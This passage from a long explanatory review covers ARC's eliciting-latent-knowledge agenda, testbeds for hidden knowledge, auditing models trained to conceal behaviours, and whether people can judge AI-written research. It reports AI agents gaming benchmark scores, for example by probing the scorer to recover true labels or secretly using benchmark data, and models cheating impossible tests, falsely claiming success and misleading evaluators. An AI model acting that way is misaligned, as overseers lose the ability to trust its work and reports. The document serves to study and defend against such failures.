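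Extending the work to trained networks requires explanations of what they have learned. ARC thinks these explanations exist because of the *no-coincidence principle*, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2023. It holds that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Neyman's version for circuits is that any surprising behavior has a short deductive argument that explains it. For example, if a circuit always outputs 1, some short argument should make this plausible, and no such argument should exist for most circuits that sometimes output 0.

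A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs. A four-bit circuit has 16 possible inputs, so a reversible one shuffles 16 items. A random shuffle has about a one in 21 trillion chance of leaving every item in place. If a complicated circuit does this, there is probably a reason, such as that its second half undoes the first.

The principle is difficult to refute. A counterexample would be a circuit with surprising behavior that has no short explanation, but failing to find an explanation doesn't prove that none exists. Matolcsi considers the principle dubious even within mathematics. According to the 2026 overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe a network's structure to an estimator, and continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag".

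Someone also has to find the explanations, which may be impossible once training is over. For example, a developer could in principle scramble a finished network with indistinguishability obfuscation. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it appears. Neyman would accept an explanation that takes as much computation as training the network. The ELK report allowed only a small amount of extra computation, so an AI-written solution could meet the newer goal and still fail the original one.

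No AI-written proof or refutation of the matching sampling principle or ARC's no-coincidence conjectures seems to be public. But Christiano (2026) reports in *Returning to ARC* that ARC's researchers already use AI extensively and that ARC is hiring someone to automate its technical work as quickly as possible.

### Would a good estimator solve ELK?

An estimator that scores well is accurate, but it may not help with ELK. Suppose the catastrophe detector checks camera footage and is fooled by a convincing fake diamond. A perfect estimator will correctly calculate that the detector almost never raises an alarm. Training the network to lower the estimated probability of an alarm could then reward better fakes, as the SmartVault's search did. Neyman acknowledges that a smarter network could fool the detector and believes ARC's research can address this, but *Competing with sampling* mostly doesn't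 discuss it.

Flagging unusual reasons was supposed to help here, but according to the 2026 overview, nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. The overview's author couldn't explain how the method would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either.

Researchers outside ARC have continued to work on mechanistic anomaly detection. *MAD Agenda* proposes conjectures; proving or refuting them would count as progress. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports detectors that worked well on some tasks but none that worked on all.

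Even an accurate estimate of a reliable detector's output might not be enough. In an old example of Christiano's, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Random inputs almost never contain these factors, so the estimated probability of a catastrophe is correct but extremely small, and training to reduce it is unlikely to change the model's behavior. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this problem and hopes for a more sophisticated method. One could try to find the probability the model itself assigns to seeing the factors, but Matolcsi points out that this is itself an ELK problem.

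Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world that nothing inside the network explains, so an explanation of the network has to assume such facts. But if the explanation can also assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it explains nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi didn't see how to separate the facts an explanation may assume from those it must explain.

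In the discussion under the post, one ARC researcher first hoped to postpone this question, but later agreed that no realistic use of the method could avoid it. Another, who had recently returned to ARC, gave a more detailed answer in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything the network computes and to take for granted only facts about the data, preferring the simplest sufficient facts. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should search for a simpler explanation.

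This rule is clearer than what ARC had before, but it makes the task more ambitious. ARC has not tested it on networks trained on real data. The researcher thought ARC could run such a test fairly soon after it manages to explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in substance.

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations for trained networks is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

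Christiano is convinced that success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but he says this should not seem obvious to other people. They may also have to judge it without much help from AI. He warns that even when AI systems speed up other work, their conceptual research may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance.

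## Experiments on models whose hidden knowledge is known

ELK matters most for questions that nobody can answer, but experimenters can't score a reporter on those. They therefore use *testbeds*, models or datasets whose hidden facts they know but keep from the method they are testing. A method that fails to recover these facts probably won't recover facts that nobody knows, but it is much less clear what success shows.

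### How to build a testbed

Experimenters first need a fact that both they and the model know. They can train the fact into the model, or choose questions that the model can answer and that they have an answer key for. They then hide the answers from the method, usually by withholding the labels for the questions used to score it. Many also train the model to answer wrongly or keep the fact secret, since otherwise asking the model would be the easiest way to find the fact.

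In these experiments, researchers often score a method by how much it closes the gap between people's accuracy without it and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true answers. If people get 60% of the answers right without the method and the classifier gets 90%, a method that gets 81% has closed 70% of the gap.

### The SmartVault in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned ARC's SmartVault into thousands of short computer programs. In each program, the vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it. A protector and a robber then each take a few actions, and the program makes three measurements: how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether a printout of the contents includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while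 other lines of code rig the shine reading and the printout. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is still there.

The training data consists of 5,000 *trusted* programs, whose actions are too simple to fool the measurements, and 20,000 *untrusted* programs, whose actions might fool them. All three measurements are wrong in 10% of the untrusted programs. The data includes every measurement but doesn't show which untrusted programs actually kept the diamond. The method's score is the probability that it ranks a program with a real diamond above one that fooled all three measurements, so guessing scores 50%.

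One technique uses cases where tampering only partly worked. In 15% of the untrusted programs, the measurements disagree, which suggests that something interfered with them. Experimenters train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text), to recognize these programs. They hope the probe will also recognize tampering that falsified all the measurements. The technique worked fairly well on the diamond programs, whether tampering was common or rare.

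Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how good the diamond results were. They write in their results section that no technique came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but in a summary table they list four that did. In another dataset, the method has to decide whether a piece of code is correct. Code that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one is wrong, yet it passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. No technique did better on this dataset than the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the techniques or the dataset caused this, because the dataset contained no examples of failed tampering that left strong evidence behind.

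A breaker could defeat the probe without running an experiment, by describing an AI that always tampers with either all of the measurements or none of them. The measurements would then never disagree because of tampering, so the probe would have nothing to learn from. Roger and colleagues expected their techniques to fail in some important cases, and they didn't test any of the techniques against a model trained to avoid detection.

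### "Quirky" models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the arithmetic questions, for example, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

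The experimenters train a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then use it to find the correct answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The training labels are ambiguous in the way that worried ARC. Because Alice's answers are correct, a probe could fit the labels by learning either what is true or what the model is about to say.

Probes that read the network's middle layers mostly learned what is true, while some that read later layers copied the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between Bob and Alice on questions of the usual difficulty, and 75% on hard questions when trained only on easy ones.

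This is encouraging, because training produced something like a direct translator without any labels for the cases where the model was wrong. But the experimenters chose which layer to read partly because they had seen which layers worked, and each model had learned its mistake in one short round of extra training. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the model's parameters in that round instead of a small add-on, the best method recovered 69% of the gap on the hard questions, down from 76%.

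### Models that keep secrets

More recent testbeds use models that actively hide something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds. One hints at a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third answers questions as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing this. A smaller language model then acts as an auditor and tries to guess the secret.

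The best methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor either started the model's answer with words like "My secret is" and let the model finish the sentence, or had the model write the user's next message, which the training in secrecy didn't cover as well. These methods revealed the instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but rarely the secret word. Methods that read activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to reveal its secret without representing the secret at that moment, in which case reading its activations then wouldn't reveal it.

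The closest thing to ARC's reporter is probably the *activation oracle*, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as which words came just before the activations or what instructions the model had received. They then tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models, although no oracle had been trained on activations from such a model. The oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. For the hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

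The oracles often guess wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to say when they are unsure. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) still found vague and made-up answers, and four changes to the training improved the oracles' abilities only slightly. They also warn that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model has just read and answer from that. Such an oracle resembles a human simulator, which answers from the footage alone. On many questions, this oracle would score as well as one that reports what the model knows.

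*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, which would help an auditor decide which answers to trust. If the auditor can list the possible answers, it should have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, the best measure was how often the oracle gave the same answer in twenty attempts. But that measure needed tuning on five known secrets, and in ELK people know the answers only to the easier questions.

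### How well auditors do now

The broadest of these testbeds uses models with hidden behaviors instead of hidden facts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. They taught each behavior in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigates a model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behavior is right.

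The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which uses another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Results depended heavily on how the experimenters had trained the target. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

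One tool lowered the success rate to 22.3% by adjusting the target's activations in a direction that experimenters had associated with honesty. The adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. More confessions therefore don't show that a method makes a model more honest.

These are no longer the best results. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report behaviors it has learned, and an agent with this add-on did substantially better on AuditBench than with any earlier tool. *WaXup* (2026) has since tested a similar method on the benchmark. The method learns from models whose planted behaviors the experimenters know, and must then describe behaviors it has never seen. This makes it more useful for audits, but it relies on the same generalization from labelled to unlabelled cases that makes ELK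 hard.

### Contrast-consistent search

A method can also score well for a different reason than its inventors think. Burns and colleagues' 2022 search for a signal of truth, the method behind the empirical approach described earlier, is called *contrast-consistent search*. To find out whether a film review is positive, it gives the model the review twice, once with the claim that it is positive and once with the claim that it is negative. It then looks for a probe that assigns each claim a number between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible penalty, averaged over many reviews:

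> (*p*(positive) + *p*(negative) − 1)² + (the smaller of *p*(positive) and *p*(negative))²

The first part is small if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second part prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 for both has a penalty of 0.25.

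Burns and colleagues' search uses no labels. Across six models and ten datasets, it was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. A natural explanation was that few things inside a model are as consistent as truth, so a search for consistency will usually find the truth.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that this explanation doesn't work. Their proof applies to any yes-or-no property of a review, such as whether it mentions a banana. Suppose a probe gives "positive" a 1 and "negative" a 0 if the review mentions a banana, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero. The probe is perfectly consistent, even though its outputs don't depend on whether the review is positive.

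The proof allows any probe, but Burns and colleagues used simple ones, which can only find properties the model represents fairly directly. Truth could still have been the only such property, so Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each review. The search often found the added word instead of the review's sentiment. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the search often found that opinion. This second result is worse for ELK, because a reporter that outputs what somebody in the text believes is close to a human simulator.

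The 4% improvement was real, but it seems to have occurred because truth was prominent in those datasets, and the search finds whatever is prominent. Repeating the original experiments would not have revealed this, as with John Wentworth's neurotransmitter measurements. Once somebody suspected another explanation, testing it took little work.

Contrast-consistent search also did worse on the quirky models when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all their questions instead of only Alice's easy ones. The share of the gap that it recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. This is a weakness because much of the method's appeal was that it needs no labels, so it should be able to learn from hard questions as well as easy ones. However, probes from this search that did well on Alice's easy questions rarely copied Bob's mistakes.

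### What a test can settle

A failure in a testbed can refute a claim that a strategy always works. The fictional paper's strategy penalizes reporters for relying on late stages of the predictor's computation. Suppose reviewers run it on the Python vault, and it selects a reporter that says a stolen diamond is safe. The paper's author might reply that training failed to find the reporter with the lowest total. Reviewers could then use the hidden answers to train an honest reporter and calculate its total. If the honest reporter fits the labels but has a higher total than the selected one, and the predictor belongs to *P*, the paper's central claim is false.

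Reviewers also have to establish that the model knew the fact. Karvonen and colleagues used models that had learned six facts, such as a favorite food, about each of 100 invented people. For the openly available models, the oracles recovered only about 14% of these facts. The models got over 80% right when asked open questions, but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form. This makes it hard to tell whether the oracles missed facts the models knew or the models barely knew them.

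Successes support only a limited conclusion. If a reporter makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, people can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.1%. A reporter with a 0.1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, since 0.999<sup>3000</sup> is about 0.05.

Few testbeds provide that many independent trials. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models, or 896 runs per tool, but those runs covered only 14 behaviors. If each behavior counts as one trial, even a tool that succeeded every time could have a failure rate as high as 19% on new behaviors, at the same level of confidence.

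An error rate of 0.1% might not be good enough. If the SmartVault compares a million plans, the reporter would be wrong about roughly a thousand of them, and a search for plans that look safe will tend to find those. The trials also come only from cases that people can label, so they don't measure the error rate on other cases. That rate could be very different, because flawless feedback can still produce an evaluation simulator, as Friedl and colleagues prove.

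### AI agents that improve a score

Testbeds produce scores, so AI agents can work on them too. In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a task that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small language model labels examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The agents had to find a training method that would make the larger model as accurate as if it had learned from the true labels. A score of 1 means the larger model reached that accuracy, and 0 means it did no better than the small model.

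The task in the main dataset was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The people only tuned existing methods, so this isn't quite a comparison of human and AI inventors. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked. But the researchers had expected several of the agents' successful ideas to fail, and understanding and checking these ideas took them far less time than coming up with them would have. One of the best methods, which scored 0.93, used contrast-consistent search as a component.

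The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On math questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right.
- On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
- They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.
- They changed a single answer, checked whether the score rose, and so worked out the true label.

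Wen and colleagues had tried to make the task hard to cheat on but had predicted none of these tricks. They fixed some, and the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

To see whether the ideas were real improvements, the researchers tried two of them on other datasets. The best one worked on math and code, while the other worked on math but failed on code. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that Anthropic was using in its products. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suspected they had applied the method badly, but also noted that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

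*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up by another team, is the source of the earlier result that agents reduced ten kinds of bad behavior in models. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents outdid the ideas of 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Some of the agents' methods secretly used benchmark data and still passed an automated review.

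These experiments show that AI agents can already do a lot of alignment research when there is a good score to improve. Wen and colleagues conclude that people should now put more of their effort into designing scores. They also hope a general solution to their problem would help with research that nobody can score, because people could then train a stronger system with their own imperfect judgments.

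For ELK, that hope depends on whether agents can judge if a score measures the right thing, which the researchers didn't test. They had settled that question beforehand and had the true labels to check the score. No such labels exist for checking whether a reporter is honest about a question nobody can answer. The agents also didn't have to weigh many related pieces of evidence and reach an overall verdict, a skill that Bowkis and colleagues propose testing separately.

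The team of agents improved faster when each agent started from a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. AI systems that look for counterexamples to an ELK proposal might likewise keep trying variations on the same few counterexamples.

### Planted and naturally learned knowledge

Testbeds are useful partly because they take little time and effort. Karvonen and colleagues trained one of their oracles in ten hours on a single high-end chip, and the banana experiment needed only an extra word in each review. Reviewers can use testbeds to reject many bad ideas before anyone spends months on the theory, and a failure can suggest a counterexample that nobody had thought of.

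Supporters of methods like contrast-consistent search also have a reason to expect results to carry over to harder questions. These methods don't learn from human labels, so training never rewards them for reproducing human mistakes. If such a method finds what a model knows on questions people can check, there is no obvious reason for it to stop working on questions they can't. The banana experiment weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. A better method might avoid the distractions that Farquhar and colleagues found, though people would still have to judge whether there were others.

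The main objection is that planted knowledge may be unusually easy to find. This happened in an early version of the secret-word experiment. Cywiński and colleagues had trained the model on a small set of conversations that were all about the secret, so its activations pointed towards the secret much of the time. This made methods that read activations look unrealistically good. When the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training, these methods became much less impressive. The researchers caution that secrets acquired naturally, over many stages of training, could be spread more widely through a model and be harder to find.

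Experimenters can answer part of this objection by studying behaviors that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a behavior but let training change only a small share of the usual parameters. A model that already tends towards the behavior should learn it more easily. After this worked on models with planted behaviors, they tried it on an open model from the Qwen family that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. With 5% of the usual parameters, training brought this behavior to 64% of the level it reached with all of them. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the model isn't known to do, the figure was zero.

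This is good evidence that a method developed on planted behaviors can work on at least some natural ones. But Kane and colleagues knew what to look for, because an earlier search through a huge number of prompts had caught the model inventing results. An auditor who hadn't thought of a behavior couldn't write the examples the method needs. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

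Ontology mismatch is harder to test. Experimenters can plant a fact only if they can describe it, so the facts in these testbeds all fit human concepts. The weak-to-strong experiments come a little closer to testing it, since the teacher is less capable than the student. But both models learned mostly from human-written text, so they probably share most of their concepts. Nobody seems to have built a testbed in which the model's concepts are alien and the experimenters still know the right answers.

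## How reliably people judge AI-written theoretical research

Experimenters can't yet test a reporter on alien concepts, so reviewers have to judge whether a proposed solution would handle such concepts. The bootstrapping argument depends on people being able to do this even though they couldn't find the solution on their own. Researchers have argued for years about whether people can, and there is now some evidence on how well specialists judge AI-written proofs.

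### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike's optimism about delegating alignment research depends on the general principle that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives examples from many areas. Computers can check solutions to many logic problems much faster than they can find them. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

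Leike's evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once had two committees judge the same papers independently. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Even so, the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

The 77% agreement makes the committees look more reliable than they are, because the conference rejects most papers. If each committee accepted a quarter of them at random, the two would agree 62.5% of the time. With 77% agreement and the same acceptance rate, each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike claimed only that people can judge whether a paper is good enough for NeurIPS.

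Leike also listed exceptions. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, so many poor ones are sold. Telling whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog is much harder than encrypting one. Leike also thought it was an open question how much easier evaluation is than generation without feedback from the real world. For example, people who had to review code without running it might find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a hidden flaw.

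Reviewers have to judge a worst-case solution to ELK without testing it against the predictors that could defeat it, because people need a verdict before they build those predictors. Leike conceded that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

John Wentworth thinks checking is hard even in everyday life. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that close research into almost any object in his house would reveal an avoidable flaw he hadn't noticed. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. One commenter, by contrast, reported looking into popular products and mostly finding good ideas they hadn't appreciated.

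Another commenter asked Wentworth whether he believed that P ≠ NP, which implies that computers can quickly check solutions to some problems that they can't quickly solve. Wentworth thinks it is probably true, but replied that it applies only to problems people can state formally. He said he couldn't write down a formula for which fridge is best for him by his own long-term values. If an AI system gave him a proof that a particular fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. Similarly, a reviewer who receives a correct proof based on a doubtful definition of "knows" can't tell from the proof whether the definition is right.

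Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* describes a mistake that nobody notices. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan, and the model produces the text that would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague uses interpretability tools to confirm that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their boss trusts the answer, even though it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

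Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment research to spot this mistake, but he expected real mistakes to be subtler. He thought even partial expertise would help, because a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the problem.

Paul Christiano had already debated this with Wentworth in 2022, in the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth argued that if developers select proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also select proposals that fool the reviewer. He expected that among all possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would take for a good alignment proposal, the good ones would be exponentially rarer than the ones that only look good.

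Christiano answered that the same count applies to documents written by people and doesn't account for the reviewer's skill. It would mean that evaluation is no easier than generation until the reviewer is almost perfect, which seemed obviously wrong to him. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

The counting argument seems to prove too much, because no author, human or AI, picks documents at random. Christiano thought evaluation was much easier than generation in mathematics, physics and computer science, even without formal statements, but hardly easier in fields that depend on complicated judgments. He put alignment somewhere in between. He thought it was easier to fool the reviewer than to do good work in a short review, but he expected good work to become the easier option fairly quickly in a long review where well-informed critics point out flaws.

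Wentworth has a narrower argument that is harder to answer. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he explained that his argument needs only one property that safety depends on to be hard to verify, not most properties. Worst-case ELK has such a property, because a solution fails if *P* leaves out even one kind of predictor that training might produce.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, objects to training the research system on judges' verdicts. In a 2025 discussion, he imagined a foundation that holds an essay contest about what it is getting wrong on AI. The judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. An AI system trained on these verdicts would write reassuring essays too. Yudkowsky accepted that developers who can recognize a solution can often train a system to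 produce one, but he argued that if the judges are flawed, the system learns to exploit their flaws. He said the same would be true of judges from his own institute.

Yudkowsky was criticizing a plan by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who agreed that training a system to tell people what they want to hear wouldn't work. Clymer wanted instead to train AI systems to imitate how careful researchers improve their views over time. People would check that a system responds to new evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable humans do, and then let it work for much longer than people could. Wentworth asked why good performance on tasks people can check should carry over to tasks they can't. Clymer's answer relied on the system not faking its good behavior, and he considered preventing such faking the main problem for people to solve. But even a system that isn't faking could have learned its judges'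 mistakes.

Leike's best argument is that people would have the same trouble judging proposals from human researchers. One commenter replied that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking right when they are wrong. People also trust a colleague's paper partly because they trust the colleague.

In the same discussion, Leike separated two versions of the principle. The strong version is that people will never accept a bad alignment proposal. Leike thought this was probably false, though it might hold for the first useful systems. Leike was fairly optimistic about the weaker version, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. The bootstrapping argument depends on something close to the strong version, because developers would rely on whatever proposal they accept.

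### What specialists found in AI-written proofs

The most relevant evidence comes from mathematicians who graded AI proofs written in ordinary language. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) tested GPT-5 on five new conjectures from their own field, a branch of optimization. They chose problems they thought a strong student could solve within a day, and supplied one or two related papers with each.

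GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five problems. Its proofs for the other two looked plausible and even convincing until Feldman and Karbasi examined them in detail and found deep flaws. Checking the proofs took so long that they tested only one model.

The specialists also had to revise their own expectations. On one problem, GPT-5 derived a different result that refuted their conjecture. A reviewer who only compared answers with what the specialists expected would have marked this correct answer wrong. On another problem, the specialists had expected an easy proof, but after studying GPT-5's failed attempt they realized they didn't have one.

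Even a largely correct proof used an inequality that holds only under a certain condition, without stating or checking that condition. The proof of Friedl and colleagues' mistakes theorem has a similar gap, so people make this kind of error too.

Current systems are far better at mathematics than GPT-5 was, so its success rate is out of date. The observation that specialists can find a wrong proof convincing at first will probably stay relevant longer, because it depends on the readers as well as the model.

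Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) organized a larger test in *First Proof Second Batch*. They collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and ran four AI systems on them for up to 24 hours, which produced 39 solutions. About 30 specialists then graded the solutions, two or three per solution, without knowing which system had written each one.

The graders could rate a solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or not worth saving. Some asked how to tell a minor error from a major one. The organizers told them to consider an error minor if they would feel no need to check another specialist's correction of it.

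Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with six or seven. One solution impressed the graders with a new approach. No system made much progress on one geometry problem.

The graders repeatedly found that the AI systems had worked out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that didn't contain the result. Checking a random sample of steps is therefore a poor way to review such a proof. If one step out of 100 contains the gap, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 20% chance of finding it, and will otherwise see only careful work. Reviewers would do better to start with the step that looks hardest. In the fictional ELK paper, that step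 is the claim that no dishonest reporter can have a lower total than the direct translator.

Specialists in this test were able to grade AI-written theory and give useful reasons for their grades. The test didn't measure how often they were wrong, because the organizers were testing the AI systems and didn't plant errors to see how many the specialists would miss.

The problems were also well defined. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the project's first set of problems, says they test the last and best-specified stage of mathematical research, when people already understand the question and the framework. Abouzaid and colleagues have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can produce useful definitions and frameworks, though they consider that work at least as important as proof. Their results are therefore good evidence that people can judge whether *T* works throughout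 a given *P*, but little evidence on whether they can judge the choice of *P* or the definition of "knows".

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human research contains plenty of errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find, even if the AI systems aren't trying to sabotage anything:

1. Training rewards approval, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
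2. AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't make and don't think to look for.
3. Their outputs are more alike, so many papers can share one error.
4. They produce far more research than people can read carefully.
5. Their arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

The first reason has some direct experimental support. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long reading passages. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

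This is what we would expect from Christiano's view of short reviews. The experiment is weaker evidence about theoretical research, where a specialist might spend days on one argument. A longer review would probably catch many of the same errors, but we can't tell how many from the experiment.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems misrepresented their own work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results are only suggestive for ELK, because the experimenters knew the tasks were impossible and could therefore tell that any claim of success was false. Nobody knows whether a worst-case solution to ELK exists, so a claim to have found one can't be dismissed in the same way.

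As an example of an unfamiliar mistake, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a test for whether another model is secretly working against its developers, and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the tested model can see the file name, it can tell what the test is for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its purpose in ways that no reviewer would consider.

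Some evidence suggests that AI systems do mathematics in an unfamiliar way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the earlier results used in AI-written proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with those used in the proofs in Thomas Heath's edition. The AI proofs were more likely to differ from Heath's when the proposition had a more complex proof. These differences were stylistic, not mistakes. But reviewers often notice an error because a proof departs from the route they expected, and this may help them least on difficult AI-written proofs, where correct proofs often depart from it too.

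The volume of AI-written research matters because careful review is slow. The 30 specialists in the First Proof test met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of specialist time per solution. At that rate, 1,000 solutions would take one person about six working years. AI agents could write that many in a few days. Bowkis and colleagues worry that reviewers under pressure would read faster and miss more.

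The fifth reason may be the least serious for ELK's central theorem, since a proof checker can confirm a formal proof that nobody understands. It is more serious for the rest of the paper. If an AI system defends its choice of *P* with concepts that people don't have, or with a sense of plausibility learned from vast amounts of data, neither reviewers nor a proof checker can check the defense.

Carlsmith points out that companies will want to automate other sciences too, which creates market pressure to solve many of these problems. This makes him reasonably optimistic about alignment research that resembles those sciences, but less so about conceptual research.

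### Ten papers with one assumption

The remaining reason, that AI outputs are more alike, affects how reviewers should combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes ten papers, each providing evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is very low. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail and the risk is much higher than the reader concluded. This can happen even if every paper is correct about how uncertain its own conclusion is.

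Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten papers each search for a predictor that an ELK proposal's *P* leaves out, and none finds one. Before reading the papers, a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that *P* is too narrow. If it is, each search has a 50% chance of missing the problem. If the searches are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024, so the reviewer's estimate that *P* is too narrow should fall from 50% to about 0.1%.

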